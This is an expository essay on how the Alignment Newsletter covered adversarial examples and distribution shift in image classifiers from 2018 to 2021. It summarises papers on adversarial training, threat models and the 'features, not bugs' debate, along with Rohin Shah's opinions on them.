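# How the Alignment Newsletter covered adversarial robustness and distribution shift, 2018 to 2021

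## The newsletter, adversarial examples and distribution shift

The Alignment Newsletter was a weekly email that summarized new work on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend. Rohin Shah started it in 2018 and edited it through issue 173, whose *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* episode dates from July 2022. Much of its material came from people who worked on alignment, but it also followed mainstream machine-learning research. For its first year and a half, it regularly included papers on fooling image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures.

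### How the newsletter worked

Shah was then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), he recalls that someone at a CHAI seminar proposed that members take turns finding new papers for each other. He already did this for his own notes, so he offered to do it for everybody. He wrote the emails inside CHAI for a little under two months, then sent the first public issue to himself and one test recipient on 9 April 2018. A year later the newsletter had 889 subscribers. This puzzled him, because he guessed that at most 100 to 200 of them could be technical safety or policy researchers. By April 2021, when he wrote *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective*, it had 2,443.

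Shah was a doctoral student until 2020, according to his CHAI profile, and then went to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Newsletter issues from his time there carry a note that the views are his own. In June 2026 the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, introduced him as DeepMind's head of AGI alignment and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

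The issue of 15 October 2018 is fairly typical of the format. Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter #28*, opened with one highlight, an item he thought most worth reading, which that week was a paper on adversarial examples. Sections by topic followed, including "Adversarial examples", "Verification" and "Robustness", and then policy, general AI progress and news. A full entry had a title, the authors, a paragraph or more of summary and sometimes an opinion labelled with its writer's name. Many entries were only a title and a link.

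Everything in the emails also went into a public spreadsheet. Shah told readers to think of him as maintaining that spreadsheet and incidentally emailing out a list of changes every week. He thought the opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature, because researchers are biased towards their own results and readers benefit from the view of someone who did not do the work.

Shah wrote the newsletter alone for the first few months. Richard Ngo volunteered in September 2018, and Dan Hendrycks joined soon after, "focusing on robustness and uncertainty", according to *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*. They were the newsletter's two outside writers in its first year, so the summaries signed "Dan H", which appear under "Adversarial examples" from issue 27 in early October 2018, are by Hendrycks. He later used the same signature for his own publication, the ML Safety Newsletter,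 and posted its second issue in December 2021 (Dan H, 2021).

More writers joined in 2019. By that September, the newsletter had eight active summarizers, all of whom could choose to be paid, and Georg Arndt had taken over as publisher, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). In April 2021, however, Shah wrote that more than half of his nine contributors no longer sent summaries and the rest sent them only occasionally.

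Shah chose at the outset to avoid strong critiques of particular pieces of research in the public newsletter. He shared his stronger disagreements on the Alignment Forum (a website for alignment research), in private conversation and in the version of the newsletter that only CHAI saw. A lukewarm opinion in a public issue may therefore understate his disagreement, and the absence of criticism is weak evidence that he agreed.

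### Small changes, large errors

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a model err, usually a normal input altered so slightly that people see no difference. The best-known case comes from a 2015 paper by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, which Gleave (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces. A network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers add a faint pattern to the photograph, and the network now labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The pattern looks like noise, but it comes from a formula:

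ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, a number that measures how wrong a model with parameters θ is about an image x whose true label is y. Its gradient with respect to x shows, for each number in the image, whether raising or lowering that number would increase the loss. The attack uses only this direction and moves every number by the same small amount ε. Each change has little effect on its own, but a colour picture 224 pixels square has about 150,000 such numbers, and the attack moves all of them in the direction that increases the loss.

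That is one kind of L_p perturbation: a change to an input whose size, measured by a chosen mathematical norm, stays below a fixed limit ε. For a change δ with components δ₁ to δₙ, the norm is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

When p = 2, the norm is ordinary distance. As p grows, the norm depends more on the largest change to any one number, and in the limit, written L∞, it equals the size of that change.

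The choice of p affects which changes an attacker may make. Researchers often use an L∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, 32 pixels square. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, stored in steps of 1/255, so the attacker may change every number by up to eight steps. Changing them all by the full amount gives an L₂ size of about 1.74, and turning one black pixel white gives about 1.73. But the single-pixel change has an L∞ size of 1, about 32 times the limit. A defender who prepares for the first change has not specifically prepared for the second. The norm and limit are part of a threat model, a description of what an attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve.

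Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. It can occur without an attacker. For example, a classifier trained on clear photographs may become less accurate in fog. The usual test would not reveal this, because test pictures normally come from the same source as the training pictures. Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published a benchmark of image corruptions, including fog, in 2018. The newsletter noted it in issue 15 and pointed to a summary elsewhere.

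### Adversarial training

The standard defence against L_p perturbations is adversarial training: training a model on the worst perturbed inputs that an attack can find within the allowed limit. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it its usual mathematical form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), which Dan H summarized in issue 27. For the L∞ case the problem is to find

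min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where L is the loss and E is the average over training examples (x, y). The inner part belongs to the attacker, who looks for the allowed change δ that makes the model most wrong about one picture. The outer part belongs to the trainer, who looks for parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average. Ordinary training is the special case ε = 0. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay that explains the same formula, points out how closely the two problems depend on each other: the defender needs a good attack in order to train at all.

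In practice, the trainer alternates between attacking pictures and adjusting θ. For each picture, the attack starts at a random point inside the permitted range and takes several gradient steps that increase the loss, moving the result back into the range whenever it leaves. The trainer then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the altered picture, with its original label. If the attack takes ten steps, each update takes about eleven gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

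Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the model trains against whatever the attack finds, and a better attack may find something worse. This weakness matters for the whole literature, because a defence that looks strong in its own paper can fail when the next group tries to break it.

In issue 27, Dan H called the paper a solid contribution because it had survived security analysis by third parties. He added that, as follow-up work had shown, the gains were limited to L∞ perturbations on small images. Even there the protection was partial. In issue 44, he reported that the method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 45.8% under attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255.

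The weakness that makes an image classifier label a panda "gibbon" could matter for advanced AI, even though that error harms nobody. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that exploitable systems would cause many alignment proposals to fail. It disputes the assumption, which it says was common in AI safety, that the weakness would disappear as systems grew more capable. It grants that a system with the right aims is not necessarily dangerous just because someone can exploit it.

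### Fifty-five entries

The newsletter's spreadsheet has 55 entries under "Adversarial examples". The table sorts them by where they appeared and by who summarized them.

| Where the entry appeared | Entries | Highlights | Shah | Dan H | Others | Nobody named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the public launch | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Issues 1–52 (April 2018 to April 2019) | 32 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
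| Issues 53–100 (April 2019 to May 2020) | 15 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Issues 101–173 (May 2020 to July 2022) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spreadsheet only, no issue | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 55 | 12 | 23 | 14 | 4 | 14 |

The total slightly overstates the coverage. Only 40 entries have any summary, and a few of those summaries are a single sentence. Fourteen entries are bare links, and another, from issue 10, has Shah's name but no text. One paper appears twice, first as a link in issue 19 and then as the highlight of issue 28. The two oldest entries carry the tag "Recon #5", which seems to refer to one of the internal emails. One of those two is a DeepMind post about programs that generate images, which is an odd fit for this heading.

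Issue 62, the August 2019 issue on why adversarial examples exist, contains seven of the 23 entries in Shah's column and seven of the twelve highlights. No later entry in the category was a highlight. Hendrycks wrote most of the summaries in the first year, twelve of the fifteen from issue 27 to issue 52. The "others" are Cody, with two, and Flo Dorner and Sudhanshu, with one each. Hendrycks was also an author of four of the works listed, and somebody else summarized each of those.

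Signed opinions are a better guide than summaries to what each writer thought, and they are distributed quite differently among the writers. Shah signed 19 in this category, 16 on entries he had summarized himself and three under summaries by Cody and Flo Dorner. Dan H signed three, all in October 2018. Shah never added an opinion to a Dan H entry, so for most of the first year's technical papers about defences, including Madry's, the spreadsheet has Hendrycks's description and nothing from Shah. Some of those descriptions include Hendrycks's own judgments, which shouldn't be mistaken for the editor's.

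Coverage thinned out well before issue 100. There is only one entry between issues 71 and 129, a pointer to the blog version of a paper the newsletter had already covered. The last five entries appeared between issues 130 and 143, and three of them are about CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text.

The newsletter as a whole was also changing, so this decline does not necessarily show a loss of interest. In *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective*, Shah said that he now summarized fewer articles at greater length and chose them partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of alignment, which had settled soon after the spring of 2019. Hendrycks, the category's main contributor, last appeared there in issue 66. The count also leaves out whatever Shah filed under "Robustness", where much of the work on distribution shift would belong. The index of issues that Shah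 (2018) kept on LessWrong shows that the subject still appeared in the title of a late issue, number 134, "Underspecification as a cause of fragility to distribution shift".

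## Contests, defences and threat models, 2018 to mid-2019

The newsletter covered adversarial examples from its first public issue. One highlight of that issue was *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), a report on a contest at NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Google Brain, an AI research group at Google, organised the contest to encourage researchers to develop new attacks and defences.

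Shah wrote that he was "not very familiar with the literature on adversarial examples" and found the report useful as an overview. He noticed that the best attacks and defences did well on average but poorly in the worst case. The best defence was very weak against at least one attack, and the best attack failed against at least one defence. Suppose a defence keeps 90% accuracy against nine attacks and 10% against a tenth. Its average is 82%, but an attacker who can try all ten will use the tenth. Shah thought this was "a bleak picture for defence", provided the attacker had enough computing power to try different methods and a way to check whether they worked.

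The next year's competition let attackers submit a limited number of inputs to a model, see its decisions and adapt their attack to it. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), the organisers' proposal, sets out these rules. Issue 19 covered the competition in one sentence.

### Birds and bicycles

In mid-September 2018, issue 24 highlighted a contest that dropped the L_p limit. Tom Brown and Catherine Olsson of Google Brain announced it in Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*. A classifier had to tell birds from bicycles, which people find very easy. An attacker could submit any image, as long as a team of human raters agreed unanimously on what it showed. The organisers threw out ambiguous pictures, such as a bird riding a bicycle, and unclear ones, such as an aerial view of a park.

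The classifier could answer "ambiguous" instead of choosing a label, and that answer never counted as a successful attack. It also had to label a clean set of test pictures with high accuracy, so it could not pass by always answering "ambiguous". The organisers would publish every defence, so attackers could design an attack for that particular model. The contest had no closing date and would run until a defence went 90 days without a confident mistake.

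For a classifier f, the usual L_p requirement is

f(x + δ) = y for every test image x with label y and every δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

and the contest's requirement is

f(x) = y or "ambiguous" for every image x that all the raters label y

Shah really liked the format, which he thought was "actually answering the question we care about" for a simple task. He also saw a difficulty for defences that rely on mathematical verification, because a computer can check a claim about every perturbation δ below a limit, but nobody can write a formal specification of the human raters' judgements.

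His own plan for a defence was to start with a lot of training data, ideally from different real-world sources. He would then shrink the model, in the hope that a simpler one would generalize better, and turn to the defences in the literature only after that.

It is unclear whether the full contest ever opened. The organisers started with a warm-up against three fixed attacks, to make sure somebody could solve the task. According to the latest notice in the contest's code repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Chongli Qin and colleagues had claimed to solve the warm-up, and the organisers were checking the claim and preparing to launch the full contest.

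One way to attack without an L_p limit already existed when Google announced the contest. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) describes how to make images from scratch with a generative adversarial network, a program that learns to turn random numbers into realistic pictures. The attacker chooses a class, say a handwritten 7, and adjusts the random numbers until the target classifier mislabels the picture, while keeping the picture realistic. The method also penalizes moving far from a randomly chosen starting point, because otherwise the search would tend to end at the same picture every time.

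Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, confirmed that the pictures showed what the attacker had asked for. The attack beat all existing defences, including certified ones, which come with a proof that no perturbation within the limit can change the label. The proofs were still valid. Shah highlighted the paper in issue 39, around New Year 2019, and pointed out that those defences assume small changes to known images, whereas these images were new.

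Shah called the attack the "clear first thing to try" and thought it worked reasonably well. He wanted to see whether adversarial training on such images would also protect a model against imperceptible perturbations.

### What a real attacker would do

Justin Gilmer and colleagues argue for more realistic rules in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), which Shah placed at the top of issue 28. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, had also worked on the panda paper and the 2017 competition. They describe a "torrent" of work on robustness to restricted perturbations, with 70 references, and argue that many of the threat models behind it are unrealistic. Attackers can often submit whatever they like, so they have no reason to keep a change invisible. In some settings they don't need to change anything, because they can submit an ordinary picture that the model already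 gets wrong.

Gilmer and colleagues also argue that a defence which lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs is likely to make a system less secure, since ordinary inputs are far more common than attacks. Suppose a system handles a million inputs, 100 of them from attackers. A defence that stops every attack but lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by three percentage points prevents at most 100 errors and adds about 30,000. It also gives attackers more existing errors to choose from. However, this comparison treats all errors as equally harmful, and an attacker will choose the damaging ones, so for a system that unlocks doors, 100 chosen errors could well be worse than 30,000 random ones.

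The paper recommends that researchers define realistic threat models and study "content-preserving" attacks, which may visibly change a picture as long as it still shows the same thing.

Dan H, who summarized the paper, called it his favourite of the year. He thought it answered media coverage and lab publicity that treated adversarial examples as "doom". He acknowledged that some people need invisible changes, such as Facebook users who alter their photos to defeat face detection. He wrote that much of the other work on small L_p perturbations could be seen as a simplified subproblem to tackle before a more realistic one. He credited the paper with prompting new tasks such as the bird-and-bicycle contest.

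By March 2019 Dan H sounded less comfortable with putting L_p robustness first. In issue 48 he summarized *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019), in which Matt Jordan and colleagues combine small L_p changes with other attacks, including slight warping of the image. Robustness under some threat models did not carry over to others. He wrote that this made it "more questionable" that researchers must achieve L_p robustness before considering anything else.

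Olsson, who co-announced the bird-and-bicycle contest, argued that adversarial examples can be an unsolved research problem without being a threat anybody faces in the real world, a distinction that explains much of this disagreement. She thought machine-learning experts usually knew the difference, but people in the media and in policy often missed it. One commenter was less sure about the experts, since many papers gave no research motivation for studying imperceptible changes. The commenter suggested that researchers might have thought they needed a real-world motivation to get a paper accepted.

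A blog post named after Gilmer's paper, *Motivating the rules of the game for adversarial example research*, separates the two purposes in much the same way. It supports using adversarial examples to understand neural networks, but ranks them as "the least of our problems" in practical security. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for breaking defences, refers to a well-known picture of a cat that a model misclassified as guacamole. He says nobody is going to carry out that attack in practice, but the error points to a weakness that also affects models in settings that matter.

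### Measured progress

On the narrower L_p problem, defences were improving. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues won the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge with the method in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which Dan H summarized in issue 44. Madry's adversarial training uses one loss, on the perturbed picture, to make the model both correct and stable. Zhang and colleagues separate the two aims:

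min over θ of E [ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ]

Here p(x) is the set of probabilities the model gives to the possible labels of x, and KL measures how much two such sets differ. The first term rewards the correct label on the clean image. The second penalizes the model when any allowed change to the image shifts those probabilities, and β sets the weight of this penalty.

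On CIFAR-10, with the same limit on perturbations, this raised accuracy under attack from Madry's 45.8% to 56.61%. Despite using a deeper network, the model lost a few percentage points of accuracy on clean pictures, a trade-off that Gilmer and colleagues had warned about. Dan H noted that the method closely resembled an earlier one, adversarial logit pairing, which the paper did not cite.

About a month later, issue 49 highlighted a larger improvement, from *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) by Cihang Xie and colleagues. They used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that, at the usual size, each have 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. Earlier adversarially trained classifiers had reached at most 1% accuracy against L∞ perturbations of 16/255. The new model reached around 40%, and the groups that had tried to break it had so far found its robustness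 close to the reported figure.

Despite the paper's title, Dan H attributed the robustness to plain adversarial training. He knew of only one earlier public attempt to use multistep adversarial training on ImageNet, and thought better training settings might explain the difference in results. Universities lacked the graphics processors for such work, so he expected that researchers outside industry might be unable to make progress on large images for many years.

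Many published claims of robustness had turned out to be wrong, and Nic Ford, Gilmer and colleagues proposed an additional check that requires no attack. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2018), which Dan H summarized in issue 32, connects adversarial examples with ordinary mistakes on noisy pictures. Take a picture and add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each of its numbers. If the model errs on a fraction μ of the noisy versions, at least half of them lie within a distance

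−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

of an input that the model gets wrong, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For an error rate of 1%, this distance is about 2.3σ. The noise itself, on a picture with 150,000 numbers, has a size of about 388σ. So a model that rarely errs in noise can still have errors very close by, and a defence that truly pushes the errors further away should also reduce mistakes in noise.

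### One norm at a time

Zhang's and Xie's defences were both tested against L∞ changes. Lukas Schott and colleagues tried to resist changes measured by several norms at once on MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. Dan H covered their method in issue 27. It compares each picture with ten generative models, one for each digit. He worked out that classifying a picture this way took about 100,000 times as long as normal, because it used 10,000 samples for each of the ten models.

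Marc Khoury and Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave a geometric reason why protection under one norm transfers badly to another. Shah summarized their paper, *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), in issue 36 that December. They assume that natural data lie on a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the d-dimensional space of possible inputs. The best decision boundary for a norm is the one furthest from the data as measured by that norm, so it can change dramatically from one norm to another. If the two classes form concentric spheres, the best L∞ boundary gives an L₂ guarantee √d times smaller than the best L₂ boundary does. That is a factor of about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions.

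The geometry also suggests why adversarial training leaves gaps. The points within ε of the surface form a d-dimensional region. Balls of radius ε around the training examples cover a tiny share of that region when d is much larger than k, even if the examples cover the surface well.

A robust boundary also needs more detail. If the spheres are a distance w apart, an ordinary classifier can put its boundary anywhere between them, but a robust one must keep it at least ε from each, within a shell of width τ = w − 2ε. Common networks build their boundaries from flat pieces. Shah reports that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove the minimum number of pieces grows as τ⁻ᵈ, so halving τ multiplies this bound by 2ᵈ. That suggests robust models need more parameters, which is in tension with Shah's idea in September of shrinking the model.

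Shah found the paper helpful for understanding how L_p balls behave in high dimensions. He was "more fuzzy" on what it meant for adversarial examples in the wider sense, which covers any input that people find obvious but a model confidently gets wrong.

Shah also disagreed with one of the paper's conclusions. Other researchers had described models that resist L∞ attacks but fail against L₂ attacks as "overfitting" to L∞. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell thought their theorem contradicted this, because the best boundaries for the two norms are different. Shah saw no contradiction, because he treated an L_p ball as a way of spreading labels, which assumes that if a picture shows a cat, everything within ε of it does too. In his view, the aim is to match the labels that people would give, and each norm captures only some of them. He was happy to say that a model trained only on L∞ balls overfits,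 since it has fitted one imperfect method at the expense of the others.

Shah accepted the theorem, so the disagreement is partly about a word. But his use of the word matters in practice, because it counts a training method as better if it works with many ways of extending the labels. This is close to his earlier wish for varied data for birds and bicycles.

In a late-2018 comment thread, Shah connected adversarial examples with generalization more directly. He was replying to Wei Dai, whose posts on human safety problems argued that human values may also fail in unfamiliar circumstances. Shah thought the analogy with adversarial examples was weaker than it seemed, because people can reason explicitly and should be able to notice when something is wrong. Dai answered that a persuasive but false argument might be an adversarial example for reasoning. Shah agreed on balance, but said that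 explicit reasoning had worked well far outside the environment in which humans evolved, whereas adversarial examples in current models could be thought of as "failures of generalization very close to the training distribution".

Dai also wondered whether different systems could protect each other by cross-checking. Shah replied that adversarial examples tend to transfer between network architectures, so combining several networks mostly doesn't help. He believed that methods resembling nearest-neighbour classification, which labels an input by its closest known examples, tended to be more robust. He had heard this in conversation and had no citations for it.

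In the same thread he recalled that around May 2018 he began to find distribution shift a very useful concept and to apply it "to everything". If he remembered correctly, that was about a month after the first public issue and before almost all of the newsletter's entries on adversarial examples.

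## The August 2019 issue on why adversarial examples exist

In late 2018 Shah told Wei Dai that an attack on one network tends to work on others too. The following May, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues at MIT (2019), proposed an explanation for this and for why such attacks exist at all. Researchers normally train a classifier only to be accurate, so it will use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people can't see. An attacker can reverse some of those patterns with a tiny change. Two networks trained on similar pictures will probably learn many of the same patterns, so the same change fools both.

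Shah gave all the highlights of issue 62 to this paper and the published comments on it. "I buy this hypothesis", he wrote.

### Useful features that break easily

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as how furry a picture looks. They scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

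E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it still predicts the label after the worst allowed change δ:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test, but under attack its correlation with the label turns negative.

Suppose an input consists of 10,000 numbers, each equal to 0.02 times the label plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of any one number gives the right label 50.8% of the time. The average of all the numbers has the same mean, but its noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01. The mean is now two standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right about 97.7% of the time. If an attacker shifts every number by 0.04 against the label, the change is only a twenty-fifth of the noise in any one number, but it moves the mean of the average to −0.02 times the label, and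 accuracy falls to about 2.3%. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) builds a feature of this kind from weak patterns in real pictures. It also shows that mixing a robust feature with a useless fragile one can satisfy the definition of a useful, non-robust feature.

A classifier may rely on such a feature even when it has a more robust one. Suppose the input also includes a number equal to the label plus noise of standard deviation 0.5. Like the fragile average, this number predicts the label correctly 97.7% of the time, but a shift of 0.04 only lowers its accuracy to 97.3%. The best combination of the two is 99.8% accurate, so training for accuracy favours using both. Under the attack, the combination's accuracy falls to about 48%.

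Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a case with two overlapping clouds of points, each with a normal distribution. The best classifier measures distance relative to how much the data vary in each direction, but the limit on the attacker's changes is the same in every direction. A small change in a direction where the data vary little can therefore be a large one by the classifier's measure. For a fixed total amount of variation, the classifier is least vulnerable when the data vary equally in every direction. Adversarial training makes the classifier act as if the data varied more evenly than they do, so it loses some useful information.

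### Pictures with the wrong labels

The first experiment tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. The researchers took a robust network, one that had already gone through adversarial training, and recorded the activations in its next-to-last layer for each training picture x. They then started from another training picture, chosen without regard to x's label, and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations. The result got x's label. In symbols, they looked for a picture x′ that minimizes

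‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂

where g gives the robust network's activations. Features that the robust network did not use should no longer predict the label in the new pictures.

A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was fairly robust on the original test set, though less so than the network that had supplied the activations. When the researchers built the pictures from an ordinary network's activations instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. So vulnerability depends partly on the data, and changing the training method is not the only way to reduce it.

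The second experiment kept only the non-robust features. The researchers took a picture of one class, say a dog, and altered it imperceptibly until an ordinary network classified it as a different target class, say a cat. They then labelled it "cat", so to a person the whole training set looked wrongly labelled. They made one version with random target classes and another in which each class had its own fixed wrong label. Then they trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

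| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, labels wrong by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is more striking because the visible content of the pictures is misleading. A network that had learned only from what people can see would have learned to call dogs cats, and would have got almost every test picture wrong.

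The group also trained five kinds of network on the fixed-rule pictures, which they had made by attacking one network. That network's adversarial examples most often fooled the kinds that had learned most from the pictures, as one would expect if adversarial examples transfer because networks share features.

### The replies in Distill

The editors of *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal, invited other researchers to test the work and published six comments on 6 August 2019, with replies from the MIT group. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer et al., 2019) reports that two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, and that both reproduced the experiments that used wrong labels.

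Eric Wallace thought the perturbations might be unnecessary. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, and had it label the 50,000 training pictures. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 pictures the first had mislabeled, keeping the wrong labels and adding no perturbations. It reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. He also had a network that recognized handwritten digits label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels recognized digits with 91% accuracy. Wallace called this a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. On his account, the wrong labels carry information about the model that produced them.

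The MIT group replied that the second model must be learning features from the first, which was their own hypothesis. If a half-trained network labels a horse on grass a frog because the picture is green, a network trained on that label learns that green suggests frogs, which is often true. Shah held the same view. He agreed that the results were distillation but thought this did not weaken the paper, because distillation probably works here by pushing the new model towards the features the old one used. That seems right for the fixed-rule labels. The wrong labels from Wallace's network depended on something in the picture, but the fixed rule assigns the same label whether or not a particular dog looks like a cat, so only the perturbation can show the new model which features go with that label.

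In his other comment, *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh asked whether robust features could explain the random-label result. A perturbation towards "cat" might slightly strengthen a robust cat feature, and a new network could learn from that. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten features that he could prove were robust. With the random labels, it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so robust features account for some of the result. (He compared this with a total of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% for CIFAR-10; the 88% matches their ImageNet figure.) With the fixed-rule labels, it reached 6.81%, worse than guessing.

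*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains the difference using a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can change it by 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature starts with no correlation to them, and the attack can raise the correlation to 0.1. If every label is wrong, the correlation starts at −1 and the attack can only raise it to −0.9, which is still in the wrong direction. Shah found this explanation "quite compelling". The explanation makes the 43.7% result better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3% result.

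### Bugs as well as features

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) challenged the paper's title most directly. Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled one network but not ten others trained in the same way from different random starting points. With an L∞ limit of 8/255, his attack succeeded 98.6% of the time against its target and 0.8% of the time against a freshly trained network, compared with 99.6% and 52.1% for a standard attack. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment with his own perturbations, the new network got 2.5% of ordinary test pictures right, so it had learned almost nothing useful from the perturbations.

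In his repeat with the standard attack under the L∞ limit, the new network gave the true label 23.7% of the time and the label suggested by the misleading visible content 40.4% of the time. Under an L₂ limit, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. The MIT group reported that networks trained on their own version relied more on the non-robust features than on the robust ones, but this evidently depends on the attack.

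Nakkiran added an artificial task whose data had no fragile features. Each picture was all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a large network on 10,000 of these pictures until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test picture. A network he stopped training after one pass through the data was robust.

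Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to rule out bugs. Their thesis was that "adversarial examples will not just go away as we fix bugs in our models".

Shah wrote that he was "more bullish on the original paper's claims than the authors themselves". Nobody could do better than 90% on Nakkiran's noisy labels, so a network that matched 99.9% of them had to be overfitting. Shah argued that networks trained on large, varied collections of real data usually don't overfit like this, and he expected bugs to become rarer. In his view, adversarial examples persist "because the features that models use are not the ones that humans ...".

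This is a better answer to the black and white pictures than to Nakkiran's first experiment. That experiment used a network trained on CIFAR-10, a real dataset with a natural task, and the attack still found a non-transferring error for nearly every picture. Shah rightly took the experiment as strong support for the idea that attacks transfer because they use real features, but it also shows that at least one ordinary classifier had many bugs. He expected bugs to decline with more data, but neither the paper nor the comments tested this.

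The remaining highlighted comment that mattered a lot to Shah's view came from Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks. They thought the MIT result was a special case of an idea that distribution shift researchers already accepted, namely that models fail in new conditions because they rely on superficial correlations. They pointed to networks that classify ImageNet photographs with 50% accuracy after a filter has removed everything but fine detail, leaving images that look plain grey to people. They also warned that adversarial training can replace one weakness with another. In one experiment, it lowered accuracy on foggy pictures from 85.7% to 55.3%.

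The MIT group agreed that L_p perturbations are a very small part of what models should withstand. Shah strongly agreed with the worldview behind the comment, though he hadn't known that the principle was generally accepted. He suggested the name "fragile correlation" instead of "superficial correlation", because these patterns are real, hold on the test set, and fail only when the distribution changes. His term covers any such pattern, whether it fails because an attacker altered the picture or because of natural conditions such as fog.

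The sixth comment, *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer* (Nakano, 2019), found that robust networks are better at repainting a photograph in the style of another picture. Shah doubted the proposed reason, since a network without one kind of fragile feature would probably use another kind.

### How Shah used the idea later

Issue 68 covered two further papers by the MIT group. In the first, the group altered one picture until a network's internal representation of it matched that of a second picture. The result still looked like the first picture when the network was an ordinary one, but like the second when it was robust, which suggests that the robust network's measure of similarity was closer to a person's. Cody, who wrote the summary, commented that vulnerable models are wrong only relative to human perception, not in an absolute sense.

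Shah agreed with Cody but accepted only part of the MIT group's conclusion. The experiment showed that pictures with similar representations also look similar to people, which had not been obvious to him in advance. He was less convinced that the robust features have the same meanings as human ones. The researchers' example was a "stripes" feature that added stripes to an animal but not to the background. When Shah tried their interactive demonstration, much of the background seemed to get stripes too. He thought the second paper, which used one robust classifier to generate and repair images, was more evidence that robust features are useful, though he had the same reservations.

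Shah returned to the 2019 paper in issue 136 (2021). Stanislav Fort had altered a picture of a cat so that OpenAI's CLIP model labelled it a dog. When Fort renamed the classes "kitty" and "hound", CLIP labelled the picture "hound". Shah called this "further validation of the broad view" in the paper. The validation is fairly weak, because CLIP turns images and captions into points in a shared space and picks the caption nearest the image. "Dog" and "hound" should lie close together there, so a perturbation that moves the picture towards one will tend to move it towards the other, whether it uses a useful feature or a bug.

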